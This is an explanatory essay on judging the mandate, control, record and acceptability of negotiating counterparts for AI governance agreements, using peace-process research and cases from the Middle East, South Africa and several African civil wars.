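# Choosing credible counterparts for AI governance agreements when their past conduct is uneven

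## What makes a negotiating counterpart credible?

A negotiating counterpart is the person or body that speaks for one side in a negotiation and that the other side agrees to deal with, such as a minister in a trade dispute or a rebel commander in a civil war. The choice is easy when whoever commands a side also has a good reputation among its opponents, but such a counterpart is hard to find for agreements on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The governments and companies able to limit the development of the most capable models have kept some promises and dropped others. University researchers and small states often have better records, but most of them neither train such models nor have authority over anyone who does.

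AI governance agreements take several forms. States may agree with other states, for instance to restrict how they use certain models or to warn each other of accidents. The most important pair is the United States and China, which have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A government may reach an agreement with a company through a contract, a licence or a voluntary commitment (a public promise that is not legally binding). Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may also agree among themselves, for example to share findings about dangerous behaviour. These forms depend on each other, because when one government promises another that it will limit training, its companies usually have to carry out that promise.

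### Four tests

Four properties of a counterpart are worth judging separately. *Mandate* is its authority to negotiate and to commit its side. *Control* is its ability to make its side carry out what it agreed. *Record* is its past conduct, both the promises it kept or broke and the harm it did. *Acceptability* is the willingness of the other parties to negotiate with it, whatever its mandate or control. This grouping is provisional. Political scientists have studied each property, mostly in wars and trade talks and under various names, but the works discussed below do not present the four together.

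A counterpart can pass some of these tests and fail others. In an invented case, two countries, Arvia and Belland, want to let inspectors visit each other's largest computing centres. Belland's security chief runs its centres and could admit inspectors tomorrow, but his president has not authorised him to offer anything. Some years ago, the chief also cut off an exchange of accident reports that he had promised to maintain. Arvia would meet him anyway because he controls access, so he passes on control and acceptability but fails on mandate and record. Belland could instead send a retired physicist whom Arvia's diplomats trust, with a letter from the president empowering her to sign. She passes every test except control. If the security chief can ignore her signature, the agreement won't get Arvia's inspectors into the centres.

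Some of these failures also take longer to repair than others. The president can give the security chief a mandate in an afternoon, but improving the chief's record would take more than a week. Giving the physicist control might mean taking it from the security chief, who may resist.

### Who speaks for a side, and who must agree at home

Scholars of peace talks have long held that each side needs someone who can speak for it. *Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000) argues that warring parties become ready to negotiate when both feel stuck in a painful deadlock from which they cannot escalate to victory, and both sense that a negotiated way out exists. Zartman's original theory also required a "valid spokesman" for each side. He later removed this from the definition because the deadlock and the way out are matters of perception, while the presence of a spokesman depends on how a party is organised. He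 still holds that productive talks need strong leadership that represents each party and can deliver its compliance, although such leadership is never enough by itself.

Zartman's condition thus combines mandate with control. It contains no demand for good conduct, and a commander with a terrible past can satisfy it.

Cunningham and Sawyer, in *Conflict Negotiations and Rebel Leader Selection*, suggest that governments judge whether a rebel leader really represents his side by looking at how he came to power. A contested election can split a rebel group, so a group that stays intact through one gives some evidence that it will also hold together during a settlement. They coded the leaders of rebel groups in civil wars active between 1989 and 2011 and compared each route to power with years in which the leadership did not change. Electing a leader raised the predicted probability of talks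 by about 12.8 percentage points. When the leader was the group's founder, the probability fell by about 16 percentage points.

The dataset has only 42 elected leaders, and groups that can organise a vote may be easier to negotiate with for other reasons, though the study controls for several, including troop strength. The study also measures whether groups enter negotiations, not whether they keep a deal. The figures don't directly apply to governments or companies, but the reasoning may, because an outsider can learn more from a leadership selection that might have split an organisation than from the leader's own assurances.

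Even a leader who plainly represents a side needs to get the deal ratified at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it. They can only accept or reject it, because any amendment reopens the bargaining. Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that an agreement needs before it can take effect, not just a parliamentary vote. If trade unions withhold the cooperation that an austerity programme requires, ratification has failed. The process is not limited to democracies. For example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

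A side's *win-set* is the set of all Level I agreements that its constituents would accept, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. If Arvia's legislature insists on at least ten inspections a year and Belland's generals will tolerate at most eight, even skilled negotiators cannot reach an agreement. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who may get better terms if he can truthfully say that his legislature would never accept a proposal. But it also makes breakdown more likely and raises the risk that he signs something his side then refuses to carry out. A plea of weakness at home is therefore both a bargaining move and a warning that he may not control his side, and the other side has to judge how much weight to give each reading.

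Under Putnam's broad definition, AI companies are among the ratifiers of an agreement between states whenever its terms depend on their cooperation. When a company itself signs an agreement, the ratifiers are its board, its investors and perhaps its senior researchers.

### Whether the organisation obeys, and whether anyone believes it

A counterpart may not know how much control it has. In *Leadership decapitation in civil war*, Erdoğdu (2025) examined this uncertainty in an extreme case, an insurgent leader arrested by the state (Abdullah Öcalan of the Kurdistan Workers' Party). Such a leader faces a *problem of control*, because he cannot be sure that his organisation will still obey him. He also faces a *problem of persuasion*, because the state will not bargain with him until he convinces it that the organisation will.

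Erdoğdu argues that a risky concession can help show whether an armed group's leader controls his fighters and is serious about negotiating. Suppose he orders a withdrawal that other commanders dislike. If the fighters leave, both he and the state learn that he still has control. The risk he took in giving the order is also evidence that he is serious. A low-risk gesture would achieve little, because a leader without control could make it too.

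An order that demands a greater sacrifice from the organisation is better proof of its leader's control, but it is also more likely to provoke desertion or a split. If the leader loses some of his control this way and the state then declines to negotiate, he has reason to move towards his own hardliners. Erdoğdu bases this account on a single case and warns that its particular sequence of events does not generalise easily, so applying it to AI is only an extrapolation.

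The head of an AI company who promises to halt a kind of training has to get researchers and managers to stop, and then show outsiders that they stopped. The second task may be harder. Work inside a data centre is much less visible than troops crossing a border, so persuading outsiders will probably depend on verification, meaning inspection, measurement or audit to check that a party does what it agreed to do.

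### When honest parties still cannot rely on each other

Even if a counterpart has a mandate, full control and a spotless record, the other side may still have good reason to doubt its promise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) defined *commitment problems* as situations in which the parties cannot attain a bargain they would all prefer, because at least one would have an incentive to renege on it. He illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible, but they do not help here because misplacing trust even once is fatal.

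The same logic can be written as an inequality. Let two states divide something worth 1, with a share *x* for state A and the rest for state B. Let *f* be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first and *s* its chance if B does, and let war cost the two states *a* and *b*. A will keep the peace only if *x* > *f* − *a*, and B only if *x* < *s* + *b*. A division that satisfies both exists only if

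*f* − *s* < *a* + *b*.

For a peaceful division to hold, the advantage of striking first must be smaller than the combined costs of war. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of what they are dividing. If A wins with probability 0.55 when it attacks and 0.45 when it defends, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, A needs at least 0.6 to stay peaceful, but B will let it have at most 0.5. No division is stable, even though war would destroy a fifth of the total.

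The inequality has no term for honesty or good will. Fearon's states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, so a nicer negotiator would not change the outcome. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages probably made war more likely in a few cases, but mostly without making attack the best choice whatever the terms on offer.

Powell (2006) objected that commitment problems explain little if they lead to conflict in a different way each time, and he identified large, rapid shifts in power as a common mechanism. Such shifts may matter most for AI. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets there. This claim is deduced from a model, and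 its strength depends on how large and lasting the first state's advantage would be, which is very much in dispute. A smaller version of the problem can arise without superintelligence. If a developer that pauses loses its customers to one that secretly continues, each has a reason to doubt the other's promise to pause, even if the people who made it are sincere.

Civil wars provide the best evidence that incentives can outweigh character. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) examines 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Seventeen led to formal peace negotiations, and nearly all of those produced at least a ceasefire accord, so the enemies could often agree on terms. Many talks then collapsed. Walter argues that this happened because a settlement required both sides to disarm, and neither could survive if the other cheated. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside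 power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the parties' initial goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

Seventeen negotiations is a small sample, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look promising, which would make guarantees seem more effective than they are. "Always" should therefore not be taken as a general rule. Still, if hatred alone decided the outcome, a guarantor should not have made so much difference.

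The finding is discouraging for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because no stronger power can enforce it the way a government can enforce an agreement between two companies in its own territory. Walter's comparison with wars between states is more encouraging. States often accept the risk of cheating if they can limit the damage, which they can do because they keep their own defences after they sign. An agreement that leaves each side able to recover from a breach requires less trust in the counterpart.

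### Three kinds of bad record

People who call a counterpart untrustworthy may mean *hostility*, a history of opposing or threatening the other side; *serious wrongdoing*, such as killing civilians or, in a company, hiding a known danger from the public; or *broken promises*. Each bears differently on whether the counterpart will keep a new promise.

Hostility is mainly evidence of what a counterpart wants. It becomes a reason to expect cheating when the counterpart would gain from the other side's loss, and the terms of an agreement can reduce that gain. A leader's known hostility may even make an agreement easier to ratify at home. Richard Nixon, a US president with a long anti-communist record, could visit Beijing in 1972 with less fear that his supporters would think him soft. Scholars still argue over how widely this "Nixon-to-China" logic applies. *The Ratification Premium* accepts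 its core but argues that dovish presidents can overcome their disadvantage, for example by cutting deals with other elites.

Serious wrongdoing first affects whether others will accept someone as a negotiating partner. Governments have cited such acts when refusing to talk to rebels, as Spain did with the Basque separatist group ETA over its killing of civilians, and Cunningham and Sawyer point out that simply negotiating with an armed group can lend it legitimacy. But a person who has done grave harm may still have kept every agreement he made. His wrongdoing is relevant to whether he will keep the next one if it involved deceiving a partner. It is also relevant if the agreement would expose him to punishment, because that gives him a motive to become a spoiler, a leader who uses violence or obstruction to wreck a peace agreement.

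Broken promises are the most direct evidence of credibility, but they are easy to misread. Putnam distinguished *voluntary defection*, in which a party reneges because it gains by it, from *involuntary defection*, in which a negotiator cannot deliver because ratification failed. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing imports for customs, but Congress refused to ratify the change. That breach is evidence about the negotiators' control over ratification, but weak evidence about their honesty. A more honest negotiator would have failed in the same way, whereas consulting Congress earlier would have addressed the problem.

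In Putnam's main case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before President Jimmy Carter acted on his promise to free domestic oil prices. By then he had an obvious temptation to renege, but he kept his promise. Putnam attributes this to the serious political and diplomatic damage that a breach would have caused. Carter's partners had worried much more that he would be unable to keep his promise than that he would choose to break it.

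It is difficult to tell whether a negotiator chose to break a promise or was prevented from keeping it, since one who chose to break it has an incentive to blame their legislature or board. Putnam also left open how far an organisation's reputation carries over to its negotiator, and the negotiator's to the organisation. The answer determines whether an old breach should count against a new counterpart after an election or a change of chief executive.

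## How do opposing sides agree on who sits at the table?

Each side normally picks its own negotiators, but the other side can refuse to meet them. Diplomats have an established procedure for such refusals. Under Article 4 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a government must obtain the host state's consent, known as *agrément*, before appointing an ambassador. It usually submits the name in private, and the host may refuse without giving a reason. A refusal therefore causes little embarrassment, and the sending government can propose someone else. If Belland proposed its security chief as ambassador, Arvia could reject him because he cut off the accident reports, and the two countries could still exchange ambassadors.

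Agrément applies to the heads of permanent missions, not to negotiators in general. It also presupposes that each government accepts the other's right to send somebody, which the parties dispute in many conflicts. The host can also keep refusing nominees. Arvia might reject Belland's candidates until Belland offered someone agreeable who had no influence over Belland's computing centres.

Parties that do not recognise each other can have voters elect the negotiators, ask a mediator to choose them, seat an unwelcome party inside someone else's delegation, or meet in secret. Israel, the Palestinians and the United States tried or considered versions of all four between 1989 and 1993.

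### Madrid, 1991

Israel had occupied the West Bank and Gaza since 1967. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), led from Tunis by Yasser Arafat, claimed to speak for all Palestinians, but the Israeli government regarded it as a terrorist organisation. In 1989 Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir proposed that Palestinians in the two territories elect representatives to negotiate self-government. This would have given the negotiators a mandate and spared Israel from dealing with the PLO. The plan faltered because Israel insisted on vetting the candidates for PLO ties, according to *The Madrid Conference, 1991* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Vetting would have weakened the negotiators' mandate, because their opponent would have decided who could stand.

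The PLO backed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War and so lost the support of the Gulf states. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, used the PLO's weakness to persuade Palestinian and Arab leaders to drop their demand that PLO officials and residents of East Jerusalem attend a peace conference. Israel objected to the East Jerusalem residents because it claimed the whole city.

A mediator who names the delegates can end an argument over who attends, but those delegates owe their seats to an outsider and may have little support at home. James Baker avoided naming anyone. In the letter that Quandt (2016) reproduces in *James Baker's Letter of Assurance to the Palestinians, October 18, 1991*, he promised that only Palestinians would choose their delegates, who were "not subject to veto from anyone". He did require delegates to come from the occupied territories, accept negotiations on two tracks and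 in phases, and be willing to live in peace with Israel. He added that nobody could force a party to sit with someone it did not want to.

Israel received its own letter on the same day. In the text published by Indiana University Press as *US Letter of Assurances to Israel, 18 October 1991* (1991), the United States promised no surprises about representation and said it was not trying to bring the PLO into the process. Israel had no formal veto over individuals, but the criteria kept out whole categories of people, and Israel could leave if it objected to anyone who met them.

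Jordan solved the remaining problem of whose seat the Palestinians would occupy. King Hussein said in a speech included in the United Nations' *Approaches/Peace process review* (1991) that he preferred an independent Palestinian delegation but offered an "umbrella". The Palestinians therefore came as half of a joint Jordanian-Palestinian delegation. A joint delegation lets a side attend without its opponent having to recognise it as a separate party, but the partners then have to separate their business from each other's. Khatib, a Palestinian delegate at the later talks in Washington, describes in *Palestinian Politics and the Middle East Peace Process* how this held them up. The Jordanians and Palestinians wanted separate tracks, Israel disagreed, and for a time all three refused to enter the negotiating room and talked in the corridor. They eventually agreed to open each round together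 and then split up, with at least one Jordanian in the Palestinian group and one Palestinian in the Jordanian group.

The Palestinians also kept the people Israel had excluded as close to the talks as they could. Faisal Husseini, a prominent East Jerusalem leader, had helped negotiate the ground rules with Baker but could not be a delegate. He announced the 14 delegates himself and took charge of seven advisers from East Jerusalem and abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Palestinians Name 14 to Attend Mideast Peace Talks, Plus 7 Advisers*. Shamir replied that Israel would not speak with the advisers.

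Shamir had told Israel's parliament that he would walk out if the Palestinian delegates ever declared that the PLO had appointed them or that they represented it. His condition covered only what they declared, and few people doubted that they depended on the PLO. Mahmoud Abbas, a senior PLO leader, later wrote that the PLO was "running everything but announcing nothing", a line quoted in Indiana University Press' *Expanded Endnotes Chapter 4*. At Madrid the head of the delegation, Haidar Abdel Shafi, complained that the Palestinians had been denied the right to declare their loyalty publicly. He then praised "our acknowledged leadership", and the talks continued.

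Khatib's account of the following months suggests that the delegation had little independence. By his list, seven of the 14 delegates belonged to Fatah, the PLO faction that Arafat led. The whole team met PLO leaders in Tunis or Amman before every round, and calls and faxes to Tunis continued during the talks. The clearest test of the delegation's independence came after Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon in December 1992 as alleged supporters of Hamas, an Islamist movement that opposed the talks. The Palestinians suspended their participation. When Arafat wanted to return to the talks the following April, Abdel Shafi told him that the public would never accept it. Arafat ordered the delegates back anyway, and everyone obeyed except Khatib and one other delegate.

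The delegates had acceptability, in the terms used for Arvia and Belland. Their mandate came from Tunis, and most of the control stayed there.

### What the veto achieved and what it cost

Shamir's government had sworn never to deal with the PLO. Israel's objections allowed it to hold direct talks with Palestinians, and Shamir could still tell his supporters that he had kept his word. The objections also preserved recognition of the PLO as a concession Israel could trade later.

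The Palestinians had considered challenging his veto. Khatib reports that the leader of the small Palestinian People's Party wanted them to insist on direct US contacts with the PLO, since Washington knew how hard it would be to hold a conference without Palestinians. Khatib thinks this might have worked, but the PLO was too weak to take the risk, and Arafat preferred an indirect role that he could enlarge later. A veto of this kind therefore works best against a side that cannot risk staying away, and it does little to show whether the people it lets in can deliver anything.

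The drawback was that Israel was negotiating with people who needed someone else's approval. This arrangement also gave the PLO a motive to make the talks fail. According to Khatib, the PLO pressed its delegates to take hard positions so that they could not reach an agreement and the PLO would look like the more flexible partner. *The Oslo Accord* (Shlaim, 1994) reports that Shimon Peres, Israel's foreign minister from 1992, compared expecting the PLO to help local leaders reach a deal to expecting the turkey to help prepare Thanksgiving dinner.

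Ten rounds of talks between December 1991 and July 1993 produced no agreement, and the choice of delegates does not fully explain the failure. The Palestinians wanted an interim authority with jurisdiction over the land, including its water, and an end to Israeli settlement building. Israel offered a council with administrative functions and refused to discuss the settlements. Khatib considers this gap the ultimate reason the talks failed, and a team of PLO officials making the same demands would have received the same answer.

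A government that distrusts the head of an AI company could face a similar problem if it insisted on dealing only with the company's safety staff. The staff might be more honest and better informed, but if the chief executive still decides what the company trains, they can do little more than carry messages. A chief executive who resents being bypassed also has reason to make them fail.

### Oslo, 1993

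Yitzhak Rabin, who succeeded Shamir in 1992, at first tried to improve the existing arrangement by lifting the veto on Husseini. He hoped a stronger local leader could bring the delegation to an agreement. When this failed, he dismissed Husseini as a "mailbox" for orders from Tunis.

Another channel had opened in January 1993, when two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting the PLO's treasurer, Ahmed Qurai, in Norway. The deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, encouraged them and kept Peres informed, but the official negotiators on both sides did not know about the talks. Since the academics held no office, Israel could have disowned the talks if they had gone badly or leaked. Peres sent the head of his ministry and a legal adviser in May, only after the talks had made progress. Shlaim counts 14 sessions over eight months.

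Secrecy also let people speak more plainly. The Norwegian diplomat Jan Egeland recalled in the Los Angeles Times (1993) that even after many rounds of talks in Washington, the two sides often did not know each other's real position.

Arafat and Rabin formally recognised each other only after the substance was settled, in letters signed on 9 and 10 September. Arafat recognised Israel's right to live in peace and security, renounced terrorism and promised to change the parts of the PLO's charter that conflicted with these commitments. In return, Rabin recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people. Peres and Abbas signed the Declaration of Principles on Palestinian self-government in Washington on 13 September, with Rabin and Arafat looking on.

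Rabin had not come to think better of Arafat's past. Shlaim lists four assessments that changed his mind:

- A deal with Syria would require Israel to leave the whole of the Golan Heights.
- The local Palestinian leaders had lost their influence.
- The Oslo talks were going well.
- Arafat was in such trouble that he had become Israel's most convenient partner, in the view of the head of military intelligence.

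Rabin was also receiving reports that Hamas was gaining support. Arafat became acceptable largely because he was weak and the alternatives looked worse. But a partner chosen for his weakness may agree to terms that he later struggles to get his own people to accept.

A drawback of the secret channel was that it bypassed the people who might have objected. The delegates who lived in the occupied territories had put the settlements first, and Khatib argues that the PLO made concessions on such matters in exchange for recognition. He is hardly neutral, since he was one of those bypassed and was writing after the peace process had collapsed. But Shlaim, an Israeli-British historian who was not a delegate, also notes that the deal did not require any settlements to be dismantled during the interim period. Changing the counterpart helped produce an agreement partly because the new counterpart wanted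 different things.

### South Africa, 1990–1994

The South African talks had the opposite difficulty. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela, so the government and its main opponent could meet openly. But many other parties also had a claim to help write a new constitution. If each could block a decision, the talks might never end. If the government and the ANC settled everything alone, the other parties might reject the result.

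The organisers of the first multi-party meeting, the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA), used a decision rule called "sufficient consensus", which they had agreed by the end of November 1991, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to CODESA 1*. A proposal could go forward over some parties' objections if enough of the others supported it for the process to continue. Nobody fixed a number of votes. In practice the government and the ANC both had to agree, and their agreement was usually enough. For example, a proposal backed by 17 small delegations out of 19 would fail if the ANC opposed it, while one backed by the ANC and the government would probably pass even if three small parties objected.

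Under the rule, a party's objection could not stop the meeting, so a government that feared obstruction had less reason to keep that party out. But a party that expected to lose every important argument gained little by staying, and some of these parties had armed supporters.

Even deciding whom to invite caused trouble. The Inkatha Freedom Party's supporters were mostly Zulu and were fighting the ANC's supporters in large parts of the country. The party attended the first session, but its leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, stayed away because the organisers had not invited the Zulu king. The Pan Africanist Congress, a rival of the ANC, did not attend at all.

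De Klerk also had to show that he still spoke for his own side. In March 1992 he asked white voters in a referendum whether to continue the reforms, and about 69% said yes. This strengthened his mandate, but CODESA's second plenary session still deadlocked in May, mainly over the size of the majority that an elected assembly would need to adopt the constitution. In June attackers from a hostel of Inkatha supporters killed more than 40 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the government of complicity and broke off the talks.

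De Klerk first tried to continue the multiparty talks without the ANC. South African History Online reports that his party met Inkatha and the liberal Democratic Party on 20 August, and they agreed that CODESA should resume in September even without the ANC. Such a meeting could have passed resolutions, but it could not have committed the ANC's followers to them. On 21 August, a government minister, Roelf Meyer, began a series of meetings with the ANC's secretary general, Cyril Ramaphosa, to remove the obstacles to negotiation, according to the *Record of Understanding Between ANC and Government* (1992) in PA-X, a database of peace agreements.

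De Klerk and Mandela approved the Record of Understanding on 26 September. According to the minutes in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *Record of Understanding* (1992), the ANC's delegates undertook to recommend to their National Executive Committee that negotiations reopen. The government could see that even Mandela's delegation had to convince its own committee, which is a small example of Putnam's second level.

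The document also committed the government to fence off certain hostels and restrict the carrying of weapons in public. Those measures mainly affected Inkatha's supporters, but Inkatha had not taken part in the negotiations. Buthelezi had warned in August that he would leave all future multi-party talks if the government excluded his party from its dealings with the ANC. He now rejected the Record and accused the government and the ANC of settling the country's future without him.

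The bilateral understanding nevertheless made the broader talks possible again. A new forum of 26 parties, including Inkatha, met from April 1993. In July the forum used sufficient consensus to set an election date over Inkatha's objections, and the party walked out. The remaining parties finished an interim constitution in November, with a promise of amnesty for political crimes. Inkatha did not agree to contest the election until 19 April 1994, a week before voting began. The ballot papers were already printed, so officials added stickers with the party's name. The terms of Inkatha's agreement included constitutional recognition for the Zulu king. Buthelezi had stayed away from the talks in 1991 because the king was not invited.

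Two parties with enough control between them could thus make a settlement and leave room for others to join. I wouldn't conclude from one case that holdouts can safely be left until later, especially since the violence between ANC and Inkatha supporters in the meantime was severe.

 The same rule would be riskier among AI developers, because a company that loses the argument could leave and keep training.

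### Does electing a leader help?

Voters did not choose the negotiators at Madrid or CODESA, but in Northern Ireland a 1996 election decided which parties could send delegates to the peace talks. The best statistical evidence on elections comes from Cunningham and Sawyer's study of rebel leaders. It covers 287 rebel groups in 133 civil wars between 1989 and 2011, counting conflicts that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. The researchers identified the leader about 97% of the time.

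They traced each group's history from its founding through academic and news sources and assigned every leader to one of seven routes to power. A leader counted as elected only if they found evidence of a vote. In about 30% of these cases, the electorate had only 88 to 200 members. They marked the route only in the year the leader took over, so the results apply only to that year. The table gives the estimates from their model with all seven routes. A positive coefficient means talks were more likely than in a year with no change of leader.

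| Route to power | Leaders | Coefficient | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected | 42 | +0.81 | 5% level |
| Chosen by rebel officers | 21 | −0.07 | Not significant |
| Inherited the position | 36 | +0.73 | Not significant |
| Founded the group | 130 | −1.02 | 5% level |
| Led a splinter group | 55 | +0.19 | Not significant |
| Merged existing groups | 37 | −2.33 | 1% level |
| Installed by an outsider | 8 | +0.74 | Not significant |

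Significance at the 5% level means that an estimate this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the route made no difference. Eight leaders installed by outsiders are too few to show whether outside selection helps or hurts. One of them was Adolfo Calero, whom the CIA put in charge of a Nicaraguan rebel force in 1983.

Cunningham and Sawyer derived the 12.8-point rise for election and the 16.2-point fall for founders from these coefficients. They also report a fall of 36.94 points for leaders of mergers. But governments and rebels negotiated in only about 20% of the years studied, and a probability of 20% cannot fall by 37 points. Each of the three figures is about 15.9 times its coefficient, which suggests that they are slopes of the model's curve rather than the full effect of moving from one category to another.

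The coefficients allow a rough check of the published points. In this type of model, a coefficient of 0.81 multiplies the odds of talks by about 2.2, so election would raise a 20% chance of talks to about 36%. The same calculation lowers that 20% to about 8% for a founder and 2% for the leader of a merger. The effects have the same directions as the published ones, but election looks slightly more helpful and mergers less harmful.

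The founder result may also partly reflect timing. A founder usually takes power in the group's first year of war, when a government may still hope to crush the rebellion. The model controls for the passage of time, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

Groups might also elect a leader because they already expect negotiations, in which case the election would not be the cause of the talks. Cunningham and Sawyer checked for this and found that talks in one year did not predict a locally chosen leader in the next. They also found that a change of leader alone did not make talks more likely. These checks support a causal explanation, but the data are observational and cannot prove it.

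An election can also split the group it is supposed to unite. In 1999 the Rally for Congolese Democracy, a rebel group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, voted to replace its leader, Ernest Wamba dia Wamba. He fled to Uganda and formed a rival faction. A government that encourages its opponents to vote on their leadership may end up having to negotiate with two counterparts, which is harder.

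Cunningham and Sawyer counted talks about ceasefires and prisoner exchanges as negotiations, but not talks about how to hold talks. In a further analysis, they found that conflicts were more likely to end when groups had chosen their leaders locally, by election or otherwise. They did not test whether the peace lasted.

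## Do agreements hold when leaders with violent records take part?

Some leaders with terrible records have signed a peace agreement, disarmed and stood for parliament. Others have signed one and used the pause to prepare for more fighting. The best-known attempt to tell them apart is a theory of spoilers that the political scientist Stephen Stedman published in 1997. In a later version, Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, divided spoilers by what they want and how firmly they want it:

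- *Limited spoilers* want something bounded, such as a share of power or safety for their followers. They may still refuse to compromise on it.
- *Greedy spoilers* want more when obstruction is cheap and less when it is costly or risky.
- *Total spoilers* want all the power, and nothing will change that goal. Any peace they sign is tactical.

Suppose a rebel general signs an agreement, then keeps his fighters out of the disarmament camps until the government gives twenty of his officers posts in the army. If he is a limited spoiler, the posts may be enough. If he is a greedy spoiler, he may take the posts and then ask for a ministry. If he is a total spoiler, he will use the time to rearm, no matter what the government offers.

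Stedman describes three ways the outside states and organisations that oversee agreements can respond to a spoiler. *Inducement* means giving him what he demands. *Socialisation* means setting rules of acceptable conduct, rewarding or punishing him according to those rules, and trying to persuade him of their value. *Coercion* means punishing him or reducing his ability to do damage, though not always by force. In the "departing-train" version, the organisers announce that the process will go ahead whether or not he joins, for instance with an election on a fixed date.

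Outside powers can also threaten to withdraw their peacekeepers, but this hurts the parties that have complied and helps any spoiler who wants the peacekeepers gone. The United Nations made such a threat in Rwanda to push President Juvénal Habyarimana to carry out an agreement he had signed. According to Stedman, the threat pressured Habyarimana but also emboldened the extremists outside the agreement, who went on to commit genocide.

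Stedman recommends meeting a limited spoiler's demands and defeating or marginalising a total one. A greedy spoiler can join if the others meet his limited goals and stop him from adding new ones. Stedman attributes most of the difference between success and catastrophe to the outside overseers, who can choose the right response only if they judge the spoiler's type correctly. He thinks their organisations' habits often lead them to misread intentions and so misjudge the type, and that they tend to offer inducements by default.

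### Can anyone tell the type in advance?

The general's refusal to disarm is consistent with all three types. It is easy to call him a total spoiler once he has gone back to war, but that doesn't help anyone who had to decide beforehand. The greedy type is especially hard to rule out because a greedy spoiler's goals grow or shrink depending on how much he would lose by pursuing them. The label therefore fits a leader who settles as well as one who resumes fighting.

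Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007), argued that a leader's opportunities explain his conduct better than his type does. Sudan offers some support. Under John Garang, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA) acted as a spoiler of one peace agreement in 1997 but signed another in 2005. *Comparing the SPLA's Role in Sudan's 1997 and 2005 Comprehensive Peace Agreements* (2014) links the reversal to changes in the group's grievances and in the costs it faced. An article summarised by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, argues that imposed or badly designed peace processes can also encourage spoiling.

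Stedman's theory can partly answer the objection, because it makes some predictions in advance. When the penalties for obstruction increase, a greedy leader should reduce his demands and a total spoiler should not. Overseers could therefore increase the penalties and watch how a leader responds. But a total spoiler may pretend to give way. Stedman notes that spoilers who have signed an agreement try to comply just enough to seem sincere without weakening their own forces. E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* nevertheless credits him with being the first scholar to insist that some parties negotiate in bad faith, for example to gain time to regroup. Confidence-building measures do not stop a leader who has already decided to fight.

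### Mozambique and Angola

Renamo, which fought the government of Mozambique from the late 1970s, had one of the worst records of any group that has come to a peace agreement. Rhodesia helped create it, South Africa later armed it, and its fighters massacred and mutilated civilians. Stedman recalls its nickname, the "Khmer Rouge of Africa".

Mozambique's 1992 peace agreement allowed Renamo to become a legal political party and promised it half the places in a new national army. Donors paid more than $10 million into a UN fund to help Renamo become a party, and some of this went to its leader, Afonso Dhlakama. The United Nations sent more than 6,000 peacekeepers. It also accepted a year's delay to the election, so most fighters had disarmed before the vote.

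Renamo stalled repeatedly. Dhlakama announced a boycott just before the vote in October 1994, then dropped it. He lost the presidential election, but Renamo won 112 of the 250 seats in parliament and stayed there. The peace lasted just over twenty years, until Renamo fighters took up arms again in 2013. That fighting was on a much smaller scale than the earlier war, in which Stedman puts the deaths at 800,000.

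Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords in 1991. The accords gave UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, the right to run for president and gave his movement half the places in a new army, but guaranteed him no share of power if he lost. The United Nations had only a few hundred military observers in a country twice the size of France, and neither side had fully disbanded its army when Angolans voted in September 1992. Savimbi came second in the first round, with about 40% of the vote. He alleged fraud and went back to war. Stedman estimates that about 300,000 people died.

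Mozambique thus had more money, more peacekeepers and earlier disarmament, and its losing side kept a place in politics. Those differences might explain the outcomes without reference to Savimbi's character. But Angola tried again with the Lusaka Protocol of 1994, which gave UNITA several ministries. The government later offered Savimbi a vice-presidency and the United Nations deployed thousands of troops, yet full-scale war resumed in 1998.

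This second failure is better evidence that Savimbi was a total spoiler, but it isn't conclusive. UNITA held diamond mines that could pay for weapons, while Renamo had lost most of its South African support and was fighting in a country exhausted by drought. A greedy leader with Savimbi's diamonds might also have kept fighting. UNITA agreed to a ceasefire within six weeks of the army killing Savimbi in February 2002, which suggests that he had been the obstacle. But the army had also nearly destroyed UNITA by then.

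### Sierra Leone and Liberia

Foday Sankoh led the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), whose fighters were notorious for cutting off civilians' hands. He signed a peace agreement in 1996 that collapsed within months, and a court in Sierra Leone later sentenced him to death for treason. The Lomé Peace Agreement of July 1999 pardoned him, gave him the status of vice-president and made him chairman of a commission in charge of the country's minerals, including the diamonds that had financed his war. It also gave the RUF ministries and an amnesty.

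The checks on Sankoh were weak. He took up his post while most of his fighters still had their weapons. The Nigerian-led force that had fought the RUF was leaving, and the UN troops replacing it arrived slowly. In May 2000, the RUF seized about 500 peacekeepers. British troops intervened, the authorities in Freetown arrested Sankoh, and the United Nations enlarged its force to about 17,000. The RUF then disarmed under another leader, and the government declared the war over in January 2002.

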